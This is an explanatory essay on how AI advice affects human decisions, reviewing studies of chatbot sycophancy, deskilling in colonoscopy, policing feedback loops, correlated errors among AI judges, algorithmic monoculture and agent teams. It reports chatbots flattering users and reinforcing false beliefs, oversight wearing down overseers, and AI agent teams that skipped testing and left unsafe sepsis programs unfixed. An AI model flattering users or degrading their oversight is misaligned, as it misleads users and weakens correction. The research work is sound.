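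The remaining risk to this user is small, though. Someone who starts at 50% confidence and reasons correctly has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they think possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. Real people also reason less well than this user, but they have other sources of information. A pharmacist, for example, would give them facts that the chatbot hadn't selected.

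### When agreeable advice still helps

The simulated chatbot only chooses facts that please the user. Real chatbots also give people information they lacked, and this can outweigh the flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money between investments, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to no chatbot.

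The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from that leaning on average. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the group without a chatbot. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

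Sycophancy still did harm, because the more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between people less than the other chatbot did. But even the more sycophantic one didn't leave people significantly further apart than they were without a chatbot.

This is the best evidence against the view that a sycophantic AI generally leads to worse decisions than no AI, because it covers many tasks and has the comparison group that Cheng and colleagues lacked. The two sets of results are compatible. A chatbot has information about investment that most people lack, so its advice can help them even when it is slanted. In a quarrel between friends, it has only what one of them has typed. Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeable replies were less likely to address the other person's point of view, which is probably the information the user most needed.

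The studies also seem to disagree about whether people want flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps to explain this. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, the model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

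About 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. People may dislike an AI that challenges them without wanting more flattery than ordinary chatbots provide. If so, market pressure won't reduce sycophancy in chatbots or keep increasing it indefinitely.

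The version people used had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions or on the quality of their emails. With around 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed modest effects.

### Is sycophancy a form of misalignment?

Someone who believes that aligned AI makes decisions safe can object that this evidence doesn't count against their view, because sycophancy is a failure of alignment. They could say that a chatbot that tells a man what he wants to hear about deceiving his girlfriend isn't doing what he wants, since he asked for advice and got flattery. On this view, the remedy is more alignment.

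Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues call it a "fragmented construct" in the full title of *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), and Batzner, Stocker and colleagues find in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that it is difficult to separate from related ideas in AI alignment. But most of the disagreement about misalignment disappears once we specify what the AI is supposed to be aligned with.

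The flattering chatbot is aligned if the target is the user's approval, since participants rated it highly and wanted to use it again. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter replying to Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng argues that sycophancy is a "predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences, and not merely a malfunction. On this view, the training succeeded in producing what users prefer, but user preference was the wrong target.

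If an aligned AI is one that does what the user intends, whether it should agree with a mistaken user depends on the request. A man who asks whether he treated his girlfriend badly normally wants to know, so an AI that hides its criticism fails him. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But he may be asking for comfort, or for both comfort and the truth, and then a reassuring answer gives him at least part of what he wants.

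If alignment means serving the user's interests, flattery that ends his relationship with his girlfriend is misaligned even if he asked for it, but kind words to someone who is grieving might not be. An AI could also serve the user's interests perfectly while neglecting his girlfriend's.

I think ordinary sycophancy doesn't show that intent-aligned AI is dangerous, because an AI that is trying to help someone find out whether they are wrong doesn't tell them they are right regardless. This is less reassuring for a developer who measures alignment by users' ratings, since the AI with the highest ratings may be the one that doesn't correct users' mistakes.

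It also doesn't cover harm that can't be seen in any single answer. Someone who checked the number puzzle chatbot's examples one at a time would find each one valid and relevant to the participant's guess. The bias is only in which examples the chatbot selects, so a tester has to compare what it says to users with different opinions to detect the bias.

A well-meaning AI could do this by accident. It needs to know about someone to foresee how its advice will affect them, but that knowledge can also make it more likely to agree with them. *Interaction context often increases sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that models often became more sycophantic when given context from a user's earlier conversations. In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), a study of AI agents in finance, accuracy dropped substantially when the models received personal information about the user that conflicted with the correct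 answer. Performance recovered when another model filtered the input first. The surgery could do something similar by having its AI sort each message before it is told what the receptionist thinks of the patient.

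## How long use changes the people who decide

A surgery that tests its receptionist and its AI together in January may find the pair safe enough, but by December the pair may be less safe even though the AI hasn't changed. Suppose they start at the surgery's original joint accuracy of 84%, with an AI that is right on 80% of messages and a receptionist who corrects 40% of its mistakes. If a year of rarely sorting messages herself leaves her able to correct only 10%, joint accuracy falls to 78%, which is worse than the AI alone, and a test of only the AI's outputs would not detect the drop.

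A person who makes decisions with an AI for a long time may lose skill from lack of practice. Her idea of what counts as urgent may also drift towards the AI's, and her decisions may alter the records used for later decisions. Unlike momentary overreliance, these changes can persist after the AI is switched off.

### Do skills fade?

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. AI detection tools mark suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor looks. These tools are aligned only to the extent that their marks are accurate, since they have no real motives.

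Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool. As *Augmentation or erosion?* reports, they compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

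Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The season was different, and the patients may have been too. If doctors used the new tool mainly on people they thought likely to have polyps, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall persisted after a statistical adjustment, but adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

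A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

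| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Adjusting for differences between patients also removed most of the inexperienced doctors' apparent four-point gain.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was on. Doctors could presumably unlearn that habit. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose, since AI had not improved their detection. The trial included only 13 doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer procedures in the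 last phase, so it could have missed a modest effect.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. But ordinary practice over those three years could have improved doctors' skills enough to hide some loss. The evidence so far fits a modest and perhaps reversible effect better than a steady decline in skill.

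Trainees face a different risk, which is that they may never acquire the skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees detected more adenomas with AI than without it. It is still unknown whether trainees who learn with AI later do well without it.

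### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some lost skills don't matter much. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think this person has lost a skill but not any power over their life.

The same reasoning could apply to colonoscopy. If the AI were always on, patients would care about how many adenomas the doctor and the AI found together, and the doctor's unaided rate would matter only when the AI failed. The fall in the unaided rate in Poland is a direct concern for patients whose doctors worked without AI.

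This reply is weaker when the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. The receptionist needs the same knowledge to notice a wrong mark as to sort the message herself. The AI's mistakes are also harder to notice than a dead GPS screen, because a message about a heart attack looks like any other message in the routine pile. The surgery can let her skill fade if the AI makes so few serious mistakes that nobody needs to catch them, and if someone else can sort messages when the AI is down, but it should then stop counting her as a safeguard.

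### When people learn the AI's bias

Practice doesn't protect the receptionist if the AI also changes what she thinks is right. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this with pictures of faces. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

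The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers. It was aligned only in the sense that its training rewarded it for matching them. It classified 65% of new sets as sad, exaggerating a small human bias, apparently because people's answers were inconsistent. When a network can find little pattern in the answers, it can still do slightly better than chance by favouring the more common one. A network trained on correct answers with a 3% tilt towards "sad" kept the tilt at 3%, but one trained on random answers with the same tilt classified every set as sad.

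A new group of 50 people judged 300 sets with this network. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before the interaction began, they chose "more sad" about 50% of the time. By the last block, they chose it 61% of the time in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that set. People who saw other humans' answers instead did not show this increase.

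In another experiment, people estimated what share of moving dots was going right. One program overstated the share by about 25 percentage points, and people's own estimates shifted about two points in the same direction. Participants believed an accurate program had influenced them more than this biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

The accurate program also improved people's own estimates, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. This supports the reply that people can learn from feedback. In a follow-up with 50 people who used only the accurate program, the improvement grew with practice. They answered before the program each time, so they hadn't simply copied it.

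The receptionist could learn from her AI in the same way, by deciding first and then looking at its mark. But if the AI consistently underrates chest pain in women, she will learn to do that too, and she won't be able to tell from the learning itself which lesson is the bad one. Her mistakes will also match the AI's more closely, so she will be less useful as a second check. These were short experiments, mostly on artificial tasks, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the changes last.

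Such drift can make an AI look better aligned than it is. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI's actions influence the preferences and values people later use to judge it. If the receptionist has adopted the AI's idea of urgency, she will agree with nearly all of its marks. The surgery's staff could mistake her agreement for an improvement in the AI unless they compared the marks with what happened to the patients.

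### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted judgement in ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They had AI classifiers search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't their own, or to actions that went against their values. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude rarely made things up. It usually endorsed what users already believed, so it was aligned mainly in the sense of being agreeable.

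| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind: relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same: health care and wellness | about 5% |
| The same: software development | under 1% |

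Severe cases are rare, but 0.076% of 100 million daily conversations would be 76,000 a day. In some of the cases behind the third row, people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said it didn't sound like them.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got below-average ratings, often because the users had come to regret it. People evidently mark an AI down for harm they notice, but they don't notice that a belief they hold is false.

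The study doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show that anyone's judgement got worse over months. It probably undercounts actual harm, because users who regret a message may not return to the conversation to say so. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain the rise. But different people may have been giving ratings by the end, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

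### When decisions change the data

Even if nobody's skill or judgement changes, today's decisions determine what people will know tomorrow. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this effect in software that uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol. In their model, the software follows the same rule throughout and every record is true. The software is output-aligned in the narrow sense that its suggestions follow from the records.

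They picture the records as coloured balls in an urn, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. A neighbourhood with more balls gets more patrols, which find more crimes and so add more balls.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime 20% of the time in North and 30% of the time in South. If police should go where the crime is, in proportion, South should get 60% of patrols. The police start with ten records from each neighbourhood and send out 100 patrols a month. On average, with rounding:

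| Month | Patrols (North, South) | Crimes found (North, South) | Total records (North, South) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 50 | 10, 15 | 20, 25 |
| 2 | 44, 56 | 9, 17 | 29, 42 |
| 3 | 41, 59 | 8, 18 | 37, 59 |
| 4 | 38, 62 | 8, 18 | 45, 78 |
| 11 | 30, 70 | 6, 21 | 91, 219 |

The split of patrols is almost right in month 3, but nothing keeps it there. After 100 months, South gets about 84%, and its share keeps rising towards 100%. The software counts the crimes found without adjusting for how hard the police looked.

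Ensign and colleagues prove that the same thing happens even when the rates are 10% and 11%. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a point that depends on the starting records and on luck, so the police never learn that the neighbourhoods are alike. Including crimes that residents report helps, because those reports don't depend on where the patrols go, but it doesn't solve the problem. If reports and patrol findings had equal weight in the example, South's share would settle at about 65% instead of 60%.

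The remedy is to throw away some of the findings. If 70% of patrols go to South, the police ignore 70% of the crimes that patrols find there and 30% of those they find in North. In month 11, that leaves about 4.2 new records from North and 6.3 from South, the correct ratio of 40 to 60. In simulations with data from Oakland, California, this correction also brought the predictions of PredPol, a commercial program, close to the assumed crime rates.

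The proof is about a simplified police force and doesn't measure how far any real city has drifted. It also assumes that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate, and the remedy may fail if they don't. A surgery could create a similar loop by updating its AI with the serious illnesses that same-day calls uncover, because patients who never get a call would add nothing to the records.

### Does overseeing an AI make people worse at it?

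People who supervise AI agents could suffer from fading skills and distorted data at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent carries out many steps and asks its user to approve some of them. Because the user does less of the work, they gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. As requests keep coming and most of them are fine, the user starts to approve them without much thought.

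Those approvals may then become training data. If a developer counts each one as a success, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Even if the developer doesn't intend it, the next version will be better aligned with what its users approve and harder for them to check.

The argument extends an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people can evaluate the results a search engine gives them, but with an agent they have to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

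Another objection is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on people's preferences can't produce it if those people have stopped checking the AI's outputs.

Their account of the training loop is plausible, but they present it as a potential danger and don't measure it. Their evidence for the loss of ability relies heavily on programmers' own reports and on research into other kinds of automation. The Norwegian trial is a reason for caution about that claim, since it found no lasting loss after doctors stopped using AI. But colonoscopy may be a favourable case, because the doctor still holds the camera and searches every time, while someone who only approves an agent's plans gets much less practice.

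### The competence shadow

An AI can also narrow what an expert thinks of without making the expert less skilled. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this in safety engineering, where engineers try to list everything that could go wrong with a product. The AI in the model is helpful and its output contains nothing false, but its list is incomplete.

Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer searched just as well after reading the AI's list, and their misses were independent, they would find about 95% together. Siddique assumes four reasons why the engineer searches less well:

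- The AI's way of dividing up the problem hides some hazards, which leaves 80% of the engineer's ability to find what the AI missed.
- Checking the AI's list takes up most of the effort, which leaves 30% of that.
- The engineer doubts hazards that the AI didn't mention and keeps only 70% of them.
- Managers see how fast the AI works and cut the time for the analysis to 60%.

Multiplying these together, the engineer finds only 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 8.6% of the hazards that the AI missed. The share they find together is then

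0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68.

The company would have done better with the engineer alone. To match the engineer's 85%, the pair would need the engineer to find 57% of what the AI missed. Alternatively, the AI would have to find about 84% of hazards by itself. (Siddique gives 74%, but that doesn't follow from the paper's own formula.)

The four percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The second accounts for most of the loss in hazards found, but it is questionable. It assumes that an engineer who puts 30% of the usual effort into searching finds only 30% as much, when people often find the obvious hazards first and so may find more. The model's result also depends heavily on the order of work. Siddique estimates that the engineer and the AI together find 90% of the hazards if the engineer makes a list before seeing the AI's.

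The cut in time is the effect most likely to get worse with use. Managers won't see quality drop after one cut, because a hazard that nobody listed doesn't appear in the document, so they have a reason to make another. In Siddique's example, this cut accounts for a drop of only two percentage points, from 70% to 68%, because the other three effects have already removed most of what the engineer would have added. The drop would be larger where engineers still did most of the searching themselves.

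Siddique keeps the percentages fixed but conjectures that in practice the shadow would be strong at first, weaken as engineers learned where the AI falls short, and perhaps return as they became complacent. If so, a company that tested its engineers only in the middle period would get the most favorable result.

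## Shared AI advice in groups and institutions

Suppose the surgery stops relying on one receptionist and has three reviewers vote on each message. Each of them is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

If all three instead follow the same AI, which is also right 90% of the time, they always vote the same way, so the majority is right only 90% of the time.

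| | Three independent reviewers | Three who follow the same AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate of each reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Majority wrong | 2.8% | 10% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 10% |

A surgery that audited its reviewers one at a time would see no difference, even though the chance that all three get the same message wrong is a hundred times higher.

The AI can make every reviewer more accurate and still make the vote less accurate. If it is right 95% of the time and every reviewer follows it, each makes half as many mistakes as before, but the vote's accuracy falls from 97.2% to 95%. This AI is aligned in the sense that it is accurate and helps each of its users. The loss would be smaller if the reviewers sometimes used their own judgment, as the radiologists with CheXpert mostly did.

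Institutions can also lose the protection of independent errors without holding a vote. A patient whose GP practice misjudges her symptoms might ring a helpline and then ask a pharmacist. If each of the three independently gets 10% of cases wrong, all three will be wrong in one case in a thousand, but if they all follow the same AI and it has that error rate, they will all be wrong in one case in ten.

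Shared advice also makes agreement less informative. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. When the three independent reviewers agree, they are right 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% for the three who follow the AI.

Disagreement is normal among independent advisers. With 20 of them, each 90% accurate, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two dissent about 61% of the time. If a large panel hardly ever splits, its members may be making the same mistakes, or the questions may be easy.

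### Do different AIs make different mistakes?

The surgery could give each reviewer a different AI. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how much this might help by asking three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. The models made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. On another 300 cases, from a dataset about safety, the models were right 71% of the time on average and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

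A standard formula converts shared errors into an effective number of judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*,

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*).

The correlation on the first 400 cases was 0.56, so the three models provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that nine models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

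Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, accurate models will all appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the key barely affected the correlation among ten weaker judges (five models, each given two different prompts). But those models were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels made little difference. Bad labels could matter much more for models that are wrong only 8% of the time.

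Other studies have found shared errors using different tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

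Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models that err independently can share more errors than random picking would predict. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Even after this adjustment, their 38 models shared more errors than chance would predict.

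A majority vote among AI models can be wrong even when one of the models is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, but to rely on it, a user would have had to know in advance which model was best.

It is also hard to choose a second AI that errs differently. Tieman and Markou found that models whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer errors. The similarity of two models' answers as sequences of text, which they measured by compressing the answers together, was a better guide. The most different pairs by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar. Hossain and colleagues found that weaker models shared few errors with leading ones, but a panel that mixed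 both kinds was right on 91.5% of the 400 cases, less often than the three leading models by themselves.

The errors AIs share spread to people only if people adopt them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for such adoption on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The errors of three older models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

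Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth over time. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, with an average squared error about half that of the best model, so they had little reason to copy an AI.

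### When every firm adopts the better tool

Organisations that compete for the same people can lose by sharing advice, a problem known as algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which two firms each want to hire one employee. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can have a human evaluator rank the candidates, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The algorithm is aligned only in the sense that it is accurate.

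Suppose two surgeries each need a receptionist and only one of the three applicants would be any good. A human evaluator ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. An algorithm ranks her first 66% of the time, second 20% and third 14%.

If both surgeries use the algorithm, they hire its top two applicants, so one of them gets the good applicant 86% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the surgery that goes first hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other surgery has a separate list and picks her over the other remaining applicant 70% of the time, so one of them gets her 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of the time. The table shows one surgery's chance of hiring her, averaged over going first and second.

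| | The other surgery uses its evaluator | The other surgery uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This surgery uses its evaluator | 44.0% | 41.9% |
| This surgery uses the algorithm | 48.2% | 43.0% |

Each surgery does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up with a 43% chance each instead of 44%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

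- When two independent, equally accurate lists put different candidates first, a list's first choice is better on average than its second.
- The firm that hires second does better on average if its rival used a less accurate list.

Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm exists that both firms will choose even though both would be better off without it. The theorem doesn't apply to every algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators. If the algorithm in the example put the good applicant in its top two more than 88% of the time, both surgeries would gain by sharing it.

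Whether the conditions hold depends on the kinds of mistakes in the lists. They always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a list is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, the first condition always fails and sharing a list does no harm.

The loss is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires, and in another, with three firms, about 0.2%. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that any number of firms, each choosing its own advice, get at least half of the best achievable total value if no candidate has negative value and every source of advice is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. Without the condition on the advice, the loss can be unlimited, so the guarantee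 may not cover a tool with a systematic bias against good candidates.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and language models. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently at random, about 0.3% would have been left out. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, since every firm was offering the same job.

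In a fuller simulation where firms competed for applicants, the firms that used language models did worst when they all used the same one. They did best with the latest model from each AI company, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection, so accuracy mattered more than variety. Hired applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared one model, because the applicants it favoured had more offers to choose from.

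### Groups that talk before deciding

An AI can help a group without telling it what to decide. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to use a text chat to choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone in a group saw four facts about each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. Each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups often fail to do this because they spend their time discussing facts that everyone already knows.

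In two-thirds of the groups, an AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and argued for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too soon. The AI was intent-aligned as far as anyone could tell, but it had no information about the candidates or the right answer. With the AI, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the AI.

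The experiment counted only unanimous choices as correct, and the AI made unanimity more likely. Part of the gain may therefore come from groups that would otherwise have split two to one in favour of the best candidate. Even with the AI, more than four in ten groups failed to choose the best candidate unanimously.

In a larger experiment by Google DeepMind and MIT, people reflected on their views with a chatbot before meeting in small groups. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that across 391 groups, this improved discussion quality by 0.31 standard deviations compared with no reflection. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. The experiment did not measure whether the groups made better decisions.

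Neither experiment tested the danger in the voting example, because neither AI gave everyone the same answer. The closest evidence concerns individuals who consult several AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people's accuracy improved in most cases after they saw three AIs' predictions, whether or not the AIs agreed. With five AIs, accuracy did not improve significantly when the predictions were almost evenly split. No controlled experiment seems to have shown yet that a group of people decides worse because they all received the same AI's answer.

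### When everyone assumes someone else has checked

Adding people to a decision can also make each of them less careful. The receptionist may assume that the company that sold the AI has tested it on chest pain. The doctor and the receptionist may each assume that the other reads the routine pile. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s, when John Darley and Bibb Latané investigated why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

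Suppose a surgery's only reviewer misses 20% of the AI's mistakes. The surgery adds a second reviewer, and each now relies on the other and misses 50%. Even if their misses are independent, both reviewers miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the mistakes, more than the one reviewer missed alone. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of earlier research, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) argue that badly defined roles make such gaps in checking more likely when people work with AI.

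The closest controlled evidence comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), though its teams consist of AI agents, not people. The study bears directly on Großmann's claim that alignment does not compose. It took five Claude models that Anthropic had trained to be aligned and compared how each behaved alone and in a team of its own copies working towards a shared goal.

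In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% at $4,000 each would cost an average of $1,080 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

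A single agent wrote the whole program. In a team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who couldn't talk to each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With two other models the gap was about 35 points, and with the remaining two it was 5 points or less.

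Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had noticed. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. But the researchers didn't control these behaviours, so the figure doesn't prove that they caused the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant.

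Many obvious remedies were unreliable, including having agents review each other's work for safety and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Two remedies worked best in combination. One was a safety lead, a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The other was a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work and gave to every programmer. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

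| | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26 | 2 |
| Safety specification | 15 | 5 |
| Both | 32 | 9 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 12 |

The specification barely changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues think the specification made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work, whereas the lead made sure somebody looked at the whole.

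A higher safety score isn't always better, since a program that treated every patient for sepsis would score 100% while treating a great many of them unnecessarily. The researchers therefore used the single agent's choice as their standard. The study also covers only Claude models, which learn in training to stay within the task they are given. A human receptionist has other reasons to speak up, such as knowing the patient or fearing blame, and to keep quiet, such as working for a doctor who dislikes being questioned. Nobody seems to have tested the two remedies on teams that include people.

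## Designing and testing the joint decision

The safety lead and the written specification made teams of AI agents safer without changing the models in them. A surgery can redesign its process in a similar way. It could give the receptionist only the messages that the AI handles badly, change the order in which she and the AI give their views, or block some of the AI's outputs before anyone acts on them. Any of these changes could make decisions less safe, so the surgery would have to test the new process with people in it.

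### Passing the hard cases to a person

In the simplest form of deferral, the AI handles some messages alone and passes the rest to the receptionist without suggesting an answer. She has no advice to anchor on, and she can't overturn the AI's correct answers on the messages it keeps. But nobody checks its answers to those messages, so the outcome depends heavily on how well the system divides the work.

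The usual objective is to make this total as small as possible:

total cost = the AI's errors on the cases it keeps + the person's errors on the cases it passes on + *k* × the number of cases it passes on,

where *k* is the cost of a person's time on one case, measured in errors. It follows that the AI should pass on a case when its own chance of error exceeds the person's by more than *k*.

Suppose the surgery thinks reading the messages is worth the receptionist's time only if she prevents at least one error per 20 messages she reads. Then *k* is 5 percentage points.

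| Type of message | Number | AI's error rate | Receptionist's error rate | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat prescriptions | 600 | 2% | 5% | AI |
| Coughs and colds | 300 | 10% | 8% | AI |
| Chest pain | 100 | 30% | 10% | Receptionist |

The AI alone would make 72 errors and the receptionist alone 64. With this division they would make 52, and she would read only 100 messages. She is also slightly better than the AI at coughs and colds, but not by enough to justify reading 300 more messages.

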